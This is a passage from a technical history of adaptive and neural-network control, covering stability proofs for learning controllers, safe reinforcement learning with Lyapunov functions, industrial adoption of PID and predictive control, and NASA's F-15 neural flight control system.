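Lewis and colleagues advise designers to add hidden units until simulations stop improving, and say that a larger network gives smaller tracking errors because it fits better. But the bound on x also depends on |W|, which can increase with the size of the network.

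Let f(x) = 3 throughout the region. One unit that is always on represents f exactly with a weight of 3, so |W|² = 9. If we instead divide the region into 100 equal parts, each with its own unit that is on only there, the network needs 100 weights of 3 to represent f exactly, so |W|² = 900. With k = 2 and s = 0.01, V is certain to fall when |x| is above 0.21 with one unit, or above 2.1 with 100 units. The larger network also has to learn the same number 100 times, and each weight learns only while x is in its part of the region.

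French and colleagues studied this effect in a 1997 paper and a 2000 journal version. They measured performance by the integral of the squared deviation plus a multiple of the squared control effort, for the worst f in a given class. The integral covers only the time the plant spends outside a small target zone, because the error never quite disappears and the total would otherwise usually be infinite.

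The basic proof shows where the cost of learning comes from. With a perfect fit and no leakage, dV/dt = −kx², so the integral of kx² over all time is at most the initial V, which is

x₀²/2 + |W|²/(2g)

if the weights start at zero. With g = 1, the second term is 4.5 for the single unit and 450 for the hundred units. To keep the same bound, the larger network has to learn a hundred times as fast.

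French and colleagues showed that Sanner and Slotine's Gaussian networks have this problem. At a fixed learning speed, no single bound on the cost holds for every grid spacing, although the sliding term keeps the loop stable. Their 2002 paper shows that raising the learning speed in the right proportion as the grid gets finer keeps the output's share of the cost bounded, but the effect on control effort was still unclear for plants with only one measured output. Faster learning also makes the loop more sensitive to actuator lag, which these proofs leave out. Orthogonal basis functions, such as suitably scaled Legendre polynomials, avoid the problem because adding more of them doesn't increase the weights needed for a given function in this way.

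French and colleagues' sufficient condition for reasonable performance can call for a large network even when the plant is simple. For one state variable, a limit on how steeply f can change and a target zone of ±0.1, it called for two polynomials of degree 98, one for each side of the zone. They also constructed a plant whose unknown function grows so fast with distance that, for any fixed learning speed, some starting points lead to instability. If the designer knows how fast the function can grow, giving units further from the target a higher learning speed prevents the instability.

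Their work also identifies a case in which learning should help. An example is a particle moving over flat ground with one narrow, steep bump in an unknown place. A fixed controller designed for the worst case must be prepared for the steepest slope everywhere. French and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average squared size of the unknown force over the region. This average is small because the bump is narrow, and they argue that a design based on it should perform better. *Performance of nonlinear approximate adaptive controllers* (French, Rogers and Szepesvári, 2003) collects these results and compares the neural designs with alternatives. The University of Southampton's research summary, *Nonlinear Adaptive Control*, reports that some of the standard designs perform much worse as resolution increases.

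### Is a bounded error enough?

Some later designs came with proofs that the error goes to zero, not just that it stays bounded. Yang and colleagues added a term that integrates the sign of the tracking error, so the controller keeps correcting until the error is zero. They prove that the error goes to zero when the controller measures the whole state, but only that it stays bounded when the controller measures just the output.

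French and colleagues thought zero error in the absence of disturbances was of little interest for these controllers, because some approximation error is nearly always present. They preferred a dead zone, which makes the output converge to a target zone that the designer chose in advance. This guarantee is stronger than ultimate boundedness with a bound that nobody can calculate, but the designer has to know enough about f to choose the network and the learning speed.

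Theorems that leave the size of the bound unknown also have a practical defense. An engineer can measure the tracking error on a test bench in an afternoon, and the measurement will usually be far more informative than a worst-case bound. Such a short test could miss the slow drift that Rohrs found, but the theorem rules out unlimited drift as long as its assumptions hold. The engineer can check several of these assumptions with ordinary measurements, such as those about the actuator's lag and the range of states the plant visits.

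## Bounding the network instead of the learning rule, 1995 to 2002

An engineer who replaces a learning rule derived from a Lyapunov function loses the stability proof that came with it. Some researchers in the 1990s therefore left the learning method open. They treated the network as a component known only within certain limits and tried to prove that the control loop was stable for every component within those limits. Robust control, the branch of control engineering that designs for imperfect models, already treated unmodelled dynamics this way.

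### The small-gain condition

The simplest such proof uses a component's gain, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. (The size of a signal here is the square root of its squared value added up over time.) Suppose a disturbance of size d enters the loop just before the network. The network's input consists of this disturbance plus whatever comes back around the loop. If the network has gain N and the rest of the loop has gain G, the part that comes back is at most GN times the size of the input. Therefore

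size of input ≤ d + GN × size of input

and, if GN is less than 1,

size of input ≤ d/(1 − GN).

To avoid assuming that the input stays finite, which is what the proof has to show, apply the inequality up to any finite time.

Kretchmar's 2000 Colorado State University dissertation, *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, illustrates the small-gain theorem with two stable components that have gains of 2 and 5. Connected in a loop, they can multiply a signal by ten on every pass.

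Suppose the network has one hidden layer of tanh units. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector of inputs. If the two layers have norms 1.5 and 0.7, the network's gain is at most 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, because tanh never increases a number's magnitude. If the rest of the loop has gain 0.8, the product is at most 0.84, so the loop is stable and magnifies a disturbance at most 6.25 times. The loop is stable however the network got its weights, even if they change while it runs, as long as the network's gain stays below 1.25 by a fixed margin.

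Suppose learning raises the first norm to 2.0. The network's gain may now be 1.4, the product is 1.12, and the proof is lost. Whether the loop is still stable depends on details that the theorem ignores. Let the rest of the loop be

dx/dt = −x + 0.8w

where w is the network's output. If w = −0.7 tanh(2x), the network pushes x toward zero and the loop is stable. If w = +0.7 tanh(2x), the network pushes the other way, and x moves off to about 0.30 on one side of zero or the other. Both networks have the same norms.

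### Sectors and scaling

A sector bound takes the sign into account. The ratio of tanh(z) to z always lies between 0 and 1, so the graph of tanh stays in the wedge, or sector, between the horizontal axis and the 45-degree line. The output −0.7 tanh(2x) therefore equals −1.4γx for some γ between 0 and 1, and the loop becomes

dx/dt = −(1 + 1.12γ)x.

Now x² falls whatever γ is and however it varies. With the plus sign, the loop is dx/dt = −(1 − 1.12γ)x, which is unstable when γ is above 0.89, so it correctly fails the test.

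Real networks have many units, each with its own γ. Suykens, De Moor and colleagues developed stability criteria for systems that alternate linear and nonlinear layers, a form that covers most neural networks. According to Kretchmar, these criteria use a computer to search for a Lyapunov function that is roughly quadratic. A small example shows why the search is worthwhile:

x₁(k+1) = tanh(0.5x₁(k) + 2x₂(k))

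x₂(k+1) = tanh(0.5x₂(k)).

The weights have a norm of about 2.1, so the small-gain test fails. But the norm depends on the units. If we measure x₂ in units a tenth as large, the weight of 2 becomes 0.2 and the norm drops to 0.61. Since tanh shrinks each number separately, the length of the vector (x₁, 10x₂) falls by at least 39% at every step, and the square of that length is a Lyapunov function. An engineer can find the right units by eye for two variables but needs a computer for dozens. The search is a convex optimization problem, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

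Suykens and colleagues also modified a training method to satisfy their stability criteria. Kretchmar calls this the leading work on stable neurocontrol, but objects that it shows only that the loop would be stable with each set of weights held fixed.

### Safe weights, unsafe changes

A loop can be stable for every fixed value of a weight and still go unstable when the weight changes. Take a trolley on a track with a little friction and a controller that pulls it toward the center with strength k:

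d²x/dt² = −0.1 dx/dt − kx.

The trolley's swings die out if k is fixed at either 1 or 4. But they grow without limit if k is 4 whenever the trolley is moving toward the center and 1 whenever it is moving away. If the trolley starts at rest one meter from the center, it swings out to 1.78 meters on the other side, then to about 3.2 meters on the next swing. This happens because the strong pull speeds it up on the way in, and the weak pull needs a greater distance to stop it on the way out.

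Kretchmar distinguishes static stability, in which the network's weights are fixed, from dynamic stability, in which they change. The small-gain test covers both but is often too strict. A less strict test of dynamic stability needs a limit on how the weights may change, which integral quadratic constraints can express.

An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality between a component's input v and output w, written as an integral of their squares and products. The simplest example is a gain of at most 1, which means that the integral of v² − w² is never negative. For tanh, w always lies between 0 and v, so the integral of w(v − w) is never negative either. The constraints may also weight some frequencies more than others. An engineer collects inequalities that are true of the uncertain components, and a computer searches for a combination of them that, given the rest of the loop, rules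 out growing signals. This search is convex too. If it fails, the loop may still be stable.

Deriving a new constraint takes a specialist, but Kretchmar was able to take two from an existing library. One describes functions like tanh, which are symmetric about zero and have a slope between 0 and 1. The other describes a number that varies slowly, with limits on its size and rate of change. When that number is a network weight, the limit on size defines the region where the proof holds, and the limit on rate restricts how fast the network may learn, which rules out sudden jumps like those of the trolley's k.

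### Learning inside a box of weights

Kretchmar worked with Charles Anderson, a computer scientist, Peter Young, a robust control specialist, and Douglas Hittle, a mechanical engineer who knew heating systems. They wanted to use reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, using a score of its performance. Kretchmar warns that such a learner might crash "thousands, even tens of thousands" of helicopters before it learned to fly one stably.

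Like the robot arm controller of Lewis and colleagues, their design adds the network's output to that of an ordinary controller, so the loop starts with acceptable performance. An engineer can also switch the network off if it fails. A critic guides the network's training but isn't part of the feedback loop, so the stability proof can ignore it. (Kretchmar rejected Q-learning, a popular method with a single network, because it finds each action by searching and leaves no explicit formula to analyze.)

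Learning then proceeds in four steps:

1. Give each weight a margin in proportion to its size, and test whether the loop is stable for all weights within their margins.
2. Enlarge or shrink all the margins together until the loop only just passes. The margins now define a box around the current weights.
3. Train the network until the next update would take a weight outside the box.
4. Compute a new box around the new weights and continue.

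The boxes are temporary, so a weight can move far from its initial value. In one run that Kretchmar plots, learning passed through five boxes. Near the edge of the region where stability can be proved, the boxes shrink toward zero size and learning stops. Elsewhere they affect only how often the computer has to repeat the test, not what the network learns.

The theorem covers only changes inside a single box. If learning passes through several boxes and then stops, the last proof still ensures that the loop is stable from then on, but no single proof limits how much the signals could grow along the way.

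Kretchmar's first test plant adds each command to its position, and the existing controller corrects a tenth of the error at every step. Adding the network cut the squared tracking error over ten simulated seconds from 33.20 to 11.73. The improvement is less impressive because Kretchmar had deliberately chosen a poor controller. Correcting the whole error at each step would have been optimal without a network.

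The second plant, a mass on a spring with friction, is more informative. The error fell from 246.6 to 76.3, again starting from a deliberately poor controller. Kretchmar trained the network three times, twice with stability tests and once without. All three runs ended with similar weights and performance. But the run without tests passed through unstable controllers during training, and Kretchmar shows one driving the plant into a large self-sustaining oscillation.

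One of the two runs with tests used the quadratic constraints. The other used a commercial tool for calculating µ, a number that is below 1 if the loop is stable for every permitted variation. At the weights that caused the oscillation, µ was 1.3. However, the tool's guarantee holds only if the uncertain parts are linear and don't change over time, and a learning network is nonlinear and changes as it learns. Kretchmar admits that the guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply, and that one could construct unstable systems that pass. The run with this tool produced the weights behind the reported 76.3. The quadratic constraints do apply to a learning network, but the software for them was an unsupported test version and ran more slowly.

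Kretchmar also describes the method as the first to guarantee stability while a network learns, but Sanner and Slotine had published such a proof in 1992 for their own learning rule. Kretchmar added a proof that allows any learning method, provided that the weights stay in the box and change slowly enough. *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) presented the method in a control engineering journal.

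### The distillation column

The hardest test was a textbook model of a distillation column, in which two flows control two concentrations. The flows have almost opposite effects. In the steady state, the first concentration changes by

87.8u₁ − 86.4u₂

and the second by 108.2u₁ − 109.6u₂. Changing the flows in opposite directions has about 140 times as much effect as changing them together.

A conventional controller inverts these equations. To raise the first concentration by 1 and leave the second alone, it sets u₁ = 0.3994 and u₂ = 0.3943. If the real column responds 20% more than expected to the first flow and 20% less to the second, the same settings would raise the first concentration by 14.8 and the second by 17.3 before any correction by feedback. Errors of this size are ordinary, so a design that is perfect for the model can perform terribly on a real column.

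*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, a set of slides by Anderson, Young and colleagues, reports squared errors on a simulated column with this mismatch. The error was 0.646 with the conventional controller, 0.286 with a robust controller designed to tolerate the mismatch, and 0.243 with the robust controller and the learning network together. Most of the improvement came from ordinary robust design, and learning reduced the error by a further 15%. Learning without the quadratic constraints eventually did just as well, but went through periods of instability first.

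All these plants were simulated. The group had built a real heating system in its laboratory, but Anderson and colleagues were still working on applying the method to it when they made the slides.

### Restricting the actions

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the learner's actions instead of its weights. They note that Kretchmar's theory allows only limited kinds of plant and learner. In their approach, which they had outlined with Engelbrecht in 2000, the learner can be anything, even a random number generator. It chooses from a short list of controllers, and the engineer first verifies that every controller on the list lowers a known Lyapunov function L.

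Suppose L is positive outside the goal, and every available action either reaches the goal or lowers L by at least Δ. Then the plant must reach the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is the starting value, because otherwise L would fall to zero or below outside the goal. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, the plant reaches the goal within 20 steps, whichever actions the learner chooses. L also never rises above its starting value on the way, which is useful for safety if high values of L correspond to danger.

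Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. If L has an upper limit U and falls by Δ with probability at least p at each step, the plant will eventually reach the goal with probability 1. But the proof relies on U/Δ of these falls in a row. With p = 0.1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed chance of that is only 10⁻²⁰, so the plant could take a very long time to reach the goal without contradicting the proof.

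In Perkins and Barto's first experiment, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly had to swing it upright by rocking it back and forth, adding energy on each swing. In suitable units, the pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it balances upright, so they defined L as 2 minus the energy. They designed two controllers that add energy by pushing in the direction of motion, one at full strength and one at half strength, with an adjustment to keep the pendulum from getting stuck. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top.

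They compared four sets of actions, with 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials for each set. After every learning trial they ran a test without exploration, and they stopped any trial at 900 steps of about a second each.

| Actions available to the learner | Reached the top in first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
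| The same two, plus constant pushes either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller, with no automatic switch-off | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The restricted learner was reliable from the start but ended up about 12% slower than the least restricted one. The fastest strategy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner. That lowers the energy for a moment, so the restriction forbids it.

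The second row shows that giving a learner safe actions isn't enough if it can also choose others. During learning trials, when the learner picked a random action a tenth of the time, the longest trial lasted 81 seconds, but some tests, in which it always followed its current policy, timed out. Exploration made the learner safer here because a bad policy could leave the pendulum in a repeating cycle that a random action would have broken.

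The contrast was starker with a simulated three-joint robot arm. Perkins and Barto measured a cost that combined distance from the target with effort. Over the last 100 rounds of testing, the unrestricted learner averaged 284 and the restricted one 320, so an engineer who looked only at average performance after training would choose the unrestricted learner. But its worst single test had a cost of 244,510, about a hundred times the restricted learner's worst of 2,412. Random disturbances hardly changed these figures.

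The method depends on having a Lyapunov function, and Perkins and Barto could construct theirs because they knew the exact equations of the pendulum and the arm. The function must also reflect the danger that matters. An arm can lower L at every step and still hit somebody standing between it and the target. (Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later took up the idea for problems with explicit safety constraints.)

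### Werbos puts safety in the utility function

Werbos took a different view in a 2002 conference paper, *Neural networks for control*, which shares its main title with the 1990 book. He wanted a general-purpose controller that gets only observations, a set of controls and a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. Safety and stability would be part of the utility function. If a crash has a very low score, a controller that maximizes expected utility will try to avoid crashes.

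His main argument was that the world is uncertain, so nobody can guarantee that bad events are impossible. He thought many users would rather minimize the probability of accidents in a realistic simulation than have a guarantee that accidents could never happen "if only the world were simple and linear". He still considered stability theory an important tool and praised the Colorado State group's results.

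He was right about the guarantees. Kretchmar's guarantee holds for a linear plant with a specified kind of uncertainty, and the bound of L/Δ steps holds only if every action lowers L by at least Δ. A utility function can also express tradeoffs that a stability theorem can't, such as accepting a rougher ride to reduce the chance of a crash.

However, a utility function doesn't limit what a controller does before it has learned which actions score well. Perkins and Barto, who weren't replying to Werbos, point out that most reinforcement learning methods don't guarantee performance during learning. The learner often starts badly, has to try unfamiliar actions, and can get worse before it gets better. In Kretchmar's mass-on-a-spring example, all three runs aimed to reduce the same tracking error. The run without stability tests still went through a large oscillation, even though that scores very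 poorly on this measure. The learner could learn from the low score only after the oscillation had happened.

Learning in simulation avoids this problem, since a simulated crash does no damage. Werbos noted that many near-term uses of neurocontrol involved learning offline, partly because it made verification easier. Perkins and Barto agree that safety during learning isn't an issue when the equations are known well enough to simulate. But a simulation also rests on a model, and it takes many runs to measure a small risk. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in a million flights, an engineer needs about three million simulated flights without an accident, and the result applies only to the simulated aircraft.

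Learning on the real plant is most useful when the engineer doesn't know the plant's equations exactly, which is also when it is hardest to be sure that an action lowers L. Perkins and Barto suggested looking for a single Lyapunov function that works for a class of plants, so that a learner could safely tune itself to whichever plant in the class it was controlling. They conjectured that this was possible and left it for future work.

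## Which adaptive and neural controllers industry adopted

Factories began buying self-tuning controllers in the 1980s, well before Perkins and Barto proposed a learner that could adjust safely to any plant it was given. The commercial controllers were much simpler. Most contained no neural network, and the most successful kind finished learning before it began to control the plant.

### Tuning a standard controller automatically

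The standard industrial controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It reacts to the present error e, to the error accumulated so far, and to how fast the error is changing:

u = u₀ + K(e + (1/T₁)∫e dt + T₂ de/dt).

An engineer chooses the settings K, T₁ and T₂. Seborg, in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, estimates that 85 to 95% of feedback loops in the process industries use this formula or the version without the last term, although both date from the 1930s.

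Finding good settings by hand takes long tests on the plant. Relay auto-tuning, which Åström and Hägglund published in 1984, needs one short experiment. The tuner pushes the input up by a fixed amount h whenever the output is below its target, and down by h whenever it is above. Most industrial processes then settle into a small, steady oscillation. If its amplitude is A, proportional control alone would reach the verge of instability at a gain of roughly

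4h/(πA).

Suppose the tuner moves a valve by 5% either way and the temperature swings by 2 degrees either way with a period of four minutes. The critical gain is then about 3.2% per degree. A classical rule sets K to 0.6 times that, or about 1.9% per degree, T₁ to two minutes and T₂ to half a minute.

The MH-96 autopilot on the X-15 also searched for the edge of instability, but it did so throughout the flight by raising its own gain. The relay tuner disturbs the plant by an amount and at a time the engineer has chosen, then leaves the settings alone. It also measures the plant at the frequency where feedback can cause instability, so the result includes actuator lags that a model might leave out.

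Self-tuning regulators keep learning by updating a model of the plant as data arrive and recalculating the controller's settings from it. The one on the ore crusher in Kiruna worked this way. Manufacturers have sold adaptive controllers since the 1980s, but Seborg judged that they had affected chemical plants less than auto-tuning or predictive control had.

Car makers mostly prepare for changing conditions in advance. Systems such as electronic stability control typically switch between gains that engineers have calibrated in simulations and on test tracks, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Active Safety Control for Automobiles* (2014). *The 5W's for Control as Part of Industry 4.0* (2019) reports that where industry does use adaptation, engineers often design it by hand for each application. For example, at a cement plant in Guidonia, Italy, the supplier ABB combined predictive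 control with an adaptation procedure made for that plant's mills and cut their energy use per ton by up to 5%, according to an IEEE Control Systems Society case study.

### Neural models inside predictive control

Factories adopted neural networks mainly as part of model predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to calculate a series of future inputs that will bring the output close to its target without breaking set limits. It applies the first input, measures the result, and recalculates.

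Shell first used its version of model predictive control in 1973. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) counted more than 4,600 applications, using figures collected from vendors starting in 1999. That was over twice as many as five years earlier. Two-thirds of the classified applications were in oil refining. Only 93 used nonlinear models, and 43 of these came from Pavilion Technologies, a Texas company whose models contained neural networks.

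These counts are rough. Each vendor decided what counted as an application, so one entry could be a controller for a whole chemical plant or an engine controller with thousands of copies. The survey also left out systems that companies built for their own use.

*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues at Pavilion, describes the company's method. Chemical companies keep years of records of their plants' inputs and outputs. A neural network learns from these records where the output eventually settles for each combination of inputs, and a separate linear model describes how it gets there. The network supplies the gain, which is how much the output eventually changes for each unit of change in the input. If the gain is 2 at the present input and 0.5 at the input needed for a new product, the controller assumes that the gain falls steadily during the change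 and uses 1.25 halfway through.

The engineer can set limits on the gains, which matters because a controller that underestimates the gain moves the input too far. If the network gives a gain of 0.1 where the true value is 1, the controller may move the input ten times as far as it should. A lower limit of 0.5 reduces that to twice as far. Piche and colleagues say that being able to limit the model's nonlinearity helped persuade engineers who were used to linear models.

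Their main example is a Chevron reactor at Cedar Bayou, Texas, that made 230,000 tons of polyethylene a year. Some of its gains varied by a factor of ten or more, and it changed products every few days. The network learned from two years of records, without special tests on the reactor. The variance of the main quality measure halved, product changes took half as long, and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. These figures come from the vendor and compare the new system with earlier operation, not with a carefully tuned alternative. However, the operators kept using the system, which had been running for two years when the paper appeared.

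Narendra wrote in 1996 that neural controllers were finally reaching the market. Pavilion's sales support that, but its 43 applications were only about 1% of the predictive controllers in the survey. Pavilion's controllers were also quite different from those in most of the stability proofs, because the network was a model inside an ordinary optimizer and learned before the controller went into service.

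Evidence from other industries is thinner. In a 2011 review of control in the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues list a neural controller for the water box, which cools hot-rolled steel, as an established technology in the metals industry, but they don't say how many were installed. Steelmakers also bought neural regulators for arc furnace electrodes in the 1990s. Ford researchers published tests of neural idle-speed control on a vehicle in 1996, but this was far from mass production. General Motors did mass-produce an engine controller, but it was a predictive one, according to Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*.

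### What the industry surveys found

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) has twice asked members of its Industry Committee how much impact different control methods have had. The first questionnaire, IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015), went to a pilot version of the committee. Thapliyal (2019), in *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems*, reports that 23 members answered, and that PID control came first, predictive control second and adaptive control near the bottom.

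For the second survey, in March 2018, 66 of the 77 members replied. IFAC (2019) published the results, which include these:

| Method | High impact | Low or no impact | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
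| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

"Intelligent control" usually covers neural networks along with other methods such as fuzzy logic, so the survey has no separate figure for neural control.

The members were not a random sample of engineers, because national organizations, technical committees and existing members had nominated them. They also gave their impressions instead of counting installations. Of the 34 with experience in the process industries, 9% thought adaptive control had had a high impact, compared with 29% of the 14 from aerospace and 30% (three people) of the 10 from the car industry. Samad and colleagues conclude that many members hadn't heard of successful applications, which companies often keep confidential.

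The categories may also hide some learning systems, since a respondent could reasonably count a relay auto-tuner as PID control and Pavilion's product as predictive control. Even so, the low rating for adaptive control agrees with Seborg's earlier judgment. In *Practice and Challenges in Chemical Process Control Applications in Japan*, Ogawa and Kano likewise name PID, conventional advanced control and predictive control as the three pillars of process control in Japan's chemical industry.

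### Why companies turned learning controllers down

The best-supported explanation is that the financial return on a learning controller is often too small. Samad and colleagues point out that a new method must compete with one that engineers have refined for years. They also report another survey, in which 31 respondents from the process industries ranked what would drive their next improvements. Cost reduction came first, and performance didn't make the top three.

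Better control makes money mainly by letting a plant run closer to a limit. Qin and Badgwell trace this argument to the French engineers who developed one of the first predictive controllers. For example, a product may be allowed to contain at most 5% impurity, and removing impurity takes energy. If the impurity fluctuates by one percentage point either way, the plant has to aim for 4%. Halving the fluctuation lets it aim for 4.5%, and the higher target saves energy. Predictive controllers do this for many variables at once, and Seborg reports that they commonly paid for themselves within 3 to 12 months. A better controller on a single flow loop may save nothing, because there may be no limit to approach.

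This explanation assumes that the existing controller is well tuned, and many aren't. *The 5W's for Control as Part of Industry 4.0* repeats an estimate that a well-tuned PID controller loses 60% of its performance in its first six months. If that is even roughly right, adaptive control had plenty to improve. But an engineer can recover much of the loss by running an auto-tuner again, without leaving adaptation switched on.

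Another explanation is that plants had nobody who could maintain a complicated controller. Qin and Badgwell think this kind of problem may have been the main reason process plants ignored an earlier method, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which their technicians and engineers either had never met or thought impractical. Predictive control is complicated too, but more than 15 vendors offered to install it ready to use. Samad and colleagues report that an ethylene plant with Honeywell's system needs either half of one engineer's time or a visit from Honeywell every three months. A shortage of expertise explains why plants avoided methods without such support, but not why they would avoid learning in particular.

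Unpredictable behavior during learning is a more specific objection, although there is little direct evidence of how often it decided a purchase. Piche and colleagues say that plants generally refuse to let engineers make test changes in several operating regions. Such plants are unlikely to accept a controller that experiments on its own.

Mistakes cost more in mass-produced goods. An engineer can correct the controller of a single chemical reactor on site, but correcting a controller installed in a hundred thousand cars requires a recall. Regulation can also make changes more expensive. Craig and colleagues write that drug makers long avoided changing the control of an approved process because they would have had to certify it again. Legal liability probably adds to this caution, though it is harder to document than recalls and recertification.

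Regulators do allow some adaptive control. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and delivers insulin automatically. According to Samad and colleagues, it uses PID control and adapts to each patient by updating its gains, internal models and insulin delivery limits every minute. More than 200,000 patients had the system by 2020. People vary widely in their response to insulin, so adaptation helps more here than in a flow loop that an engineer has already tuned.

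### Did stability proofs decide what industry bought?

Process plants preferred predictive control to LQG control, although LQG had the stronger stability proofs. LQG minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort over an unlimited future, and it provably stabilizes almost any linear plant if the model is perfect. But it has no direct way to respect limits on valves, temperatures or pressures, and a plant usually makes the most money when it runs at those limits.

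Predictive control handled the limits, but the commercial versions looked only a finite time ahead, so the LQG proof no longer applied. Qin and Badgwell list "lack of nominal stability" among their weaknesses, which means that nothing guarantees a stable loop even if the model is perfect. One possible result is the runaway input that Narendra and Parthasarathy saw in simulation. Let the plant be

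y(k+1) = 2u(k−1) − u(k)

so that raising u lowers y for one step before raising it. Suppose u has been zero, the target for y is 1, and the controller looks one step ahead. It holds the output at exactly 1 by choosing u = −1, then −3, −7, −15 and so on.

A controller that considers where the output y will eventually settle holds u = 1. The output dips to −1 for one step and then stays at 1. Vendors generally make the controller look far enough ahead for the effects of all its planned moves to settle, which avoids this failure, though without a general proof. But limits can bring the failure back. A strict rule that y must never fall below zero forbids the dip, so only the runaway inputs would reach the target.

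By the 1990s researchers had designed predictive controllers with stability proofs that covered such limits. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of these designs. Engineers instead simulated the loop with deliberate errors in the model, then checked the model's predictions on the real plant before letting the controller act. Qin and Badgwell warned that nobody can simulate every combination of limits. They would have preferred algorithms that were stable by design, but customers bought thousands of the existing ones.

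Stability theory has had more influence on some products that nobody retunes after sale. Samad and colleagues report that Seagate has shipped billions of hard-disk suspensions since 2007 with controllers designed by µ-synthesis, which uses the same number µ that Kretchmar calculated to test for stability. A design tool that Honeywell released for engine makers in 2011 also chooses settings that satisfy a small-gain condition. Both use the theory to design a fixed controller that tolerates differences between units, so neither needs a proof about learning.

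### What the adopted systems had in common

In a typical process plant, a predictive controller sends targets about once a minute to PID controllers, which adjust the valves about once a second. The predictive controller can change the targets only within set limits on size and speed, and if an operator switches it off, the PID controllers can hold the plant at the last targets. Pavilion's neural models worked within this arrangement. They were trained on old records, and new measurements corrected their predictions during operation, so the network did not have to be trained further.

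This arrangement helps explain why customers could accept a controller without a stability proof. Most of the plants were already stable without the predictive controller, and operators had minutes or hours to notice a mistake. An unstable aircraft depends on its controller for stability, and its pilot has much less time to notice a mistake.

Extremum seeking is a method that keeps learning in service, and manufacturers of chip-making equipment have adopted it. It adjusts a setting θ to maximize some measured quantity J, such as brightness, without a model of how J depends on θ. The controller adds a small oscillation to its current estimate θ̂ and watches how J responds. Suppose that

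J = J* − (θ − θ*)²

where J* is the maximum and θ* is the unknown best setting. The controller applies θ = θ̂ + a sin ωt, multiplies the measured J by sin ωt, and uses the product to update the estimate:

dθ̂/dt = gJ sin ωt.

Averaged over a cycle, most of the terms cancel and leave

dθ̂/dt = −ga(θ̂ − θ*).

The estimate therefore moves toward the best setting. If J responds more than a quarter of a cycle late, the average has the wrong sign and the estimate moves away, a weakness the MIT rule shared. So the oscillation has to be slow enough for the plant to keep up.

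Krstic (2024), in *Machine Learning*, describes the chip-making application. Machines that print the finest features on chips need extreme-ultraviolet light, which they produce by accurately hitting droplets of molten tin with laser pulses tens of thousands of times a second. Krstic says extremum seeking made the process stable "after all else had been tried", and credits a 2013 patent by engineers at Cymer, which makes these light sources. Krstic is an advocate of the method rather than a neutral source, since he has worked on it for decades and one of the engineers was his former student.

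Krstic and Wang published the stability proof in 1997, well before the product appeared. Krstic believes the proof revived a method invented in 1922, and it may well have helped the method reach Cymer by attracting researchers to it. But by Krstic's account, Cymer used the method in its light source because the alternatives had failed. The application also suits a controller that learns while in use. The controller can measure the result directly, its deliberate oscillation keeps the data informative, and a poor adjustment mostly just reduces the light output.

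## Neural networks in flight control, 1999 to 2011

A controller that keeps learning can do more harm in an aircraft than in a machine that makes light, but it could also do more good. An aircraft can't shut down in flight when a part breaks, and the engineers who tuned its controller mostly assumed that the part would work. Crews have landed some badly damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, 2006) credits most of those landings to very skilled and very lucky pilots. Their project, NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to reduce the skill and luck required.

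The project's first network finished learning before takeoff. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) explains that it stored wind-tunnel results, such as how strongly the nose pitches when the tail surfaces move. On early flights the engineers only recorded the network's outputs. They then connected it to a controller that used those outputs to calculate its own gains. They finished these tests in April 1999. SpaceNews reported that later flights evaluated a network that learned online. The second-generation system, which flew from 2006, let a learning network change how the aircraft handled.

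### The second-generation design

The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Its controller worked in four steps:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation the aircraft should make.
2. A simplified model of the aircraft's aerodynamics gave the surface movements that would produce this rotation.
3. Ordinary PID feedback corrected the remaining error.
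4. A neural network for each axis (pitch, roll and yaw) added a further correction.

The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch command, the pitch error, the angle of attack and a constant. NASA's original design also multiplied inputs together, which would have let the network represent nonlinear functions. The engineers removed the products to limit the number of weights and make the effect of each input easier to analyze. What flew was a weighted sum:

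correction = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + … + W₇B₇

where the B's are the inputs. Slides that accompany Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009), in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, justify neural networks on the ground that they are universal approximators. This one wasn't. It was a linear controller with adjustable gains, much closer to the adaptive controllers of 1980 than to the networks in the approximation theorems.

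The weights changed 80 times a second according to

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

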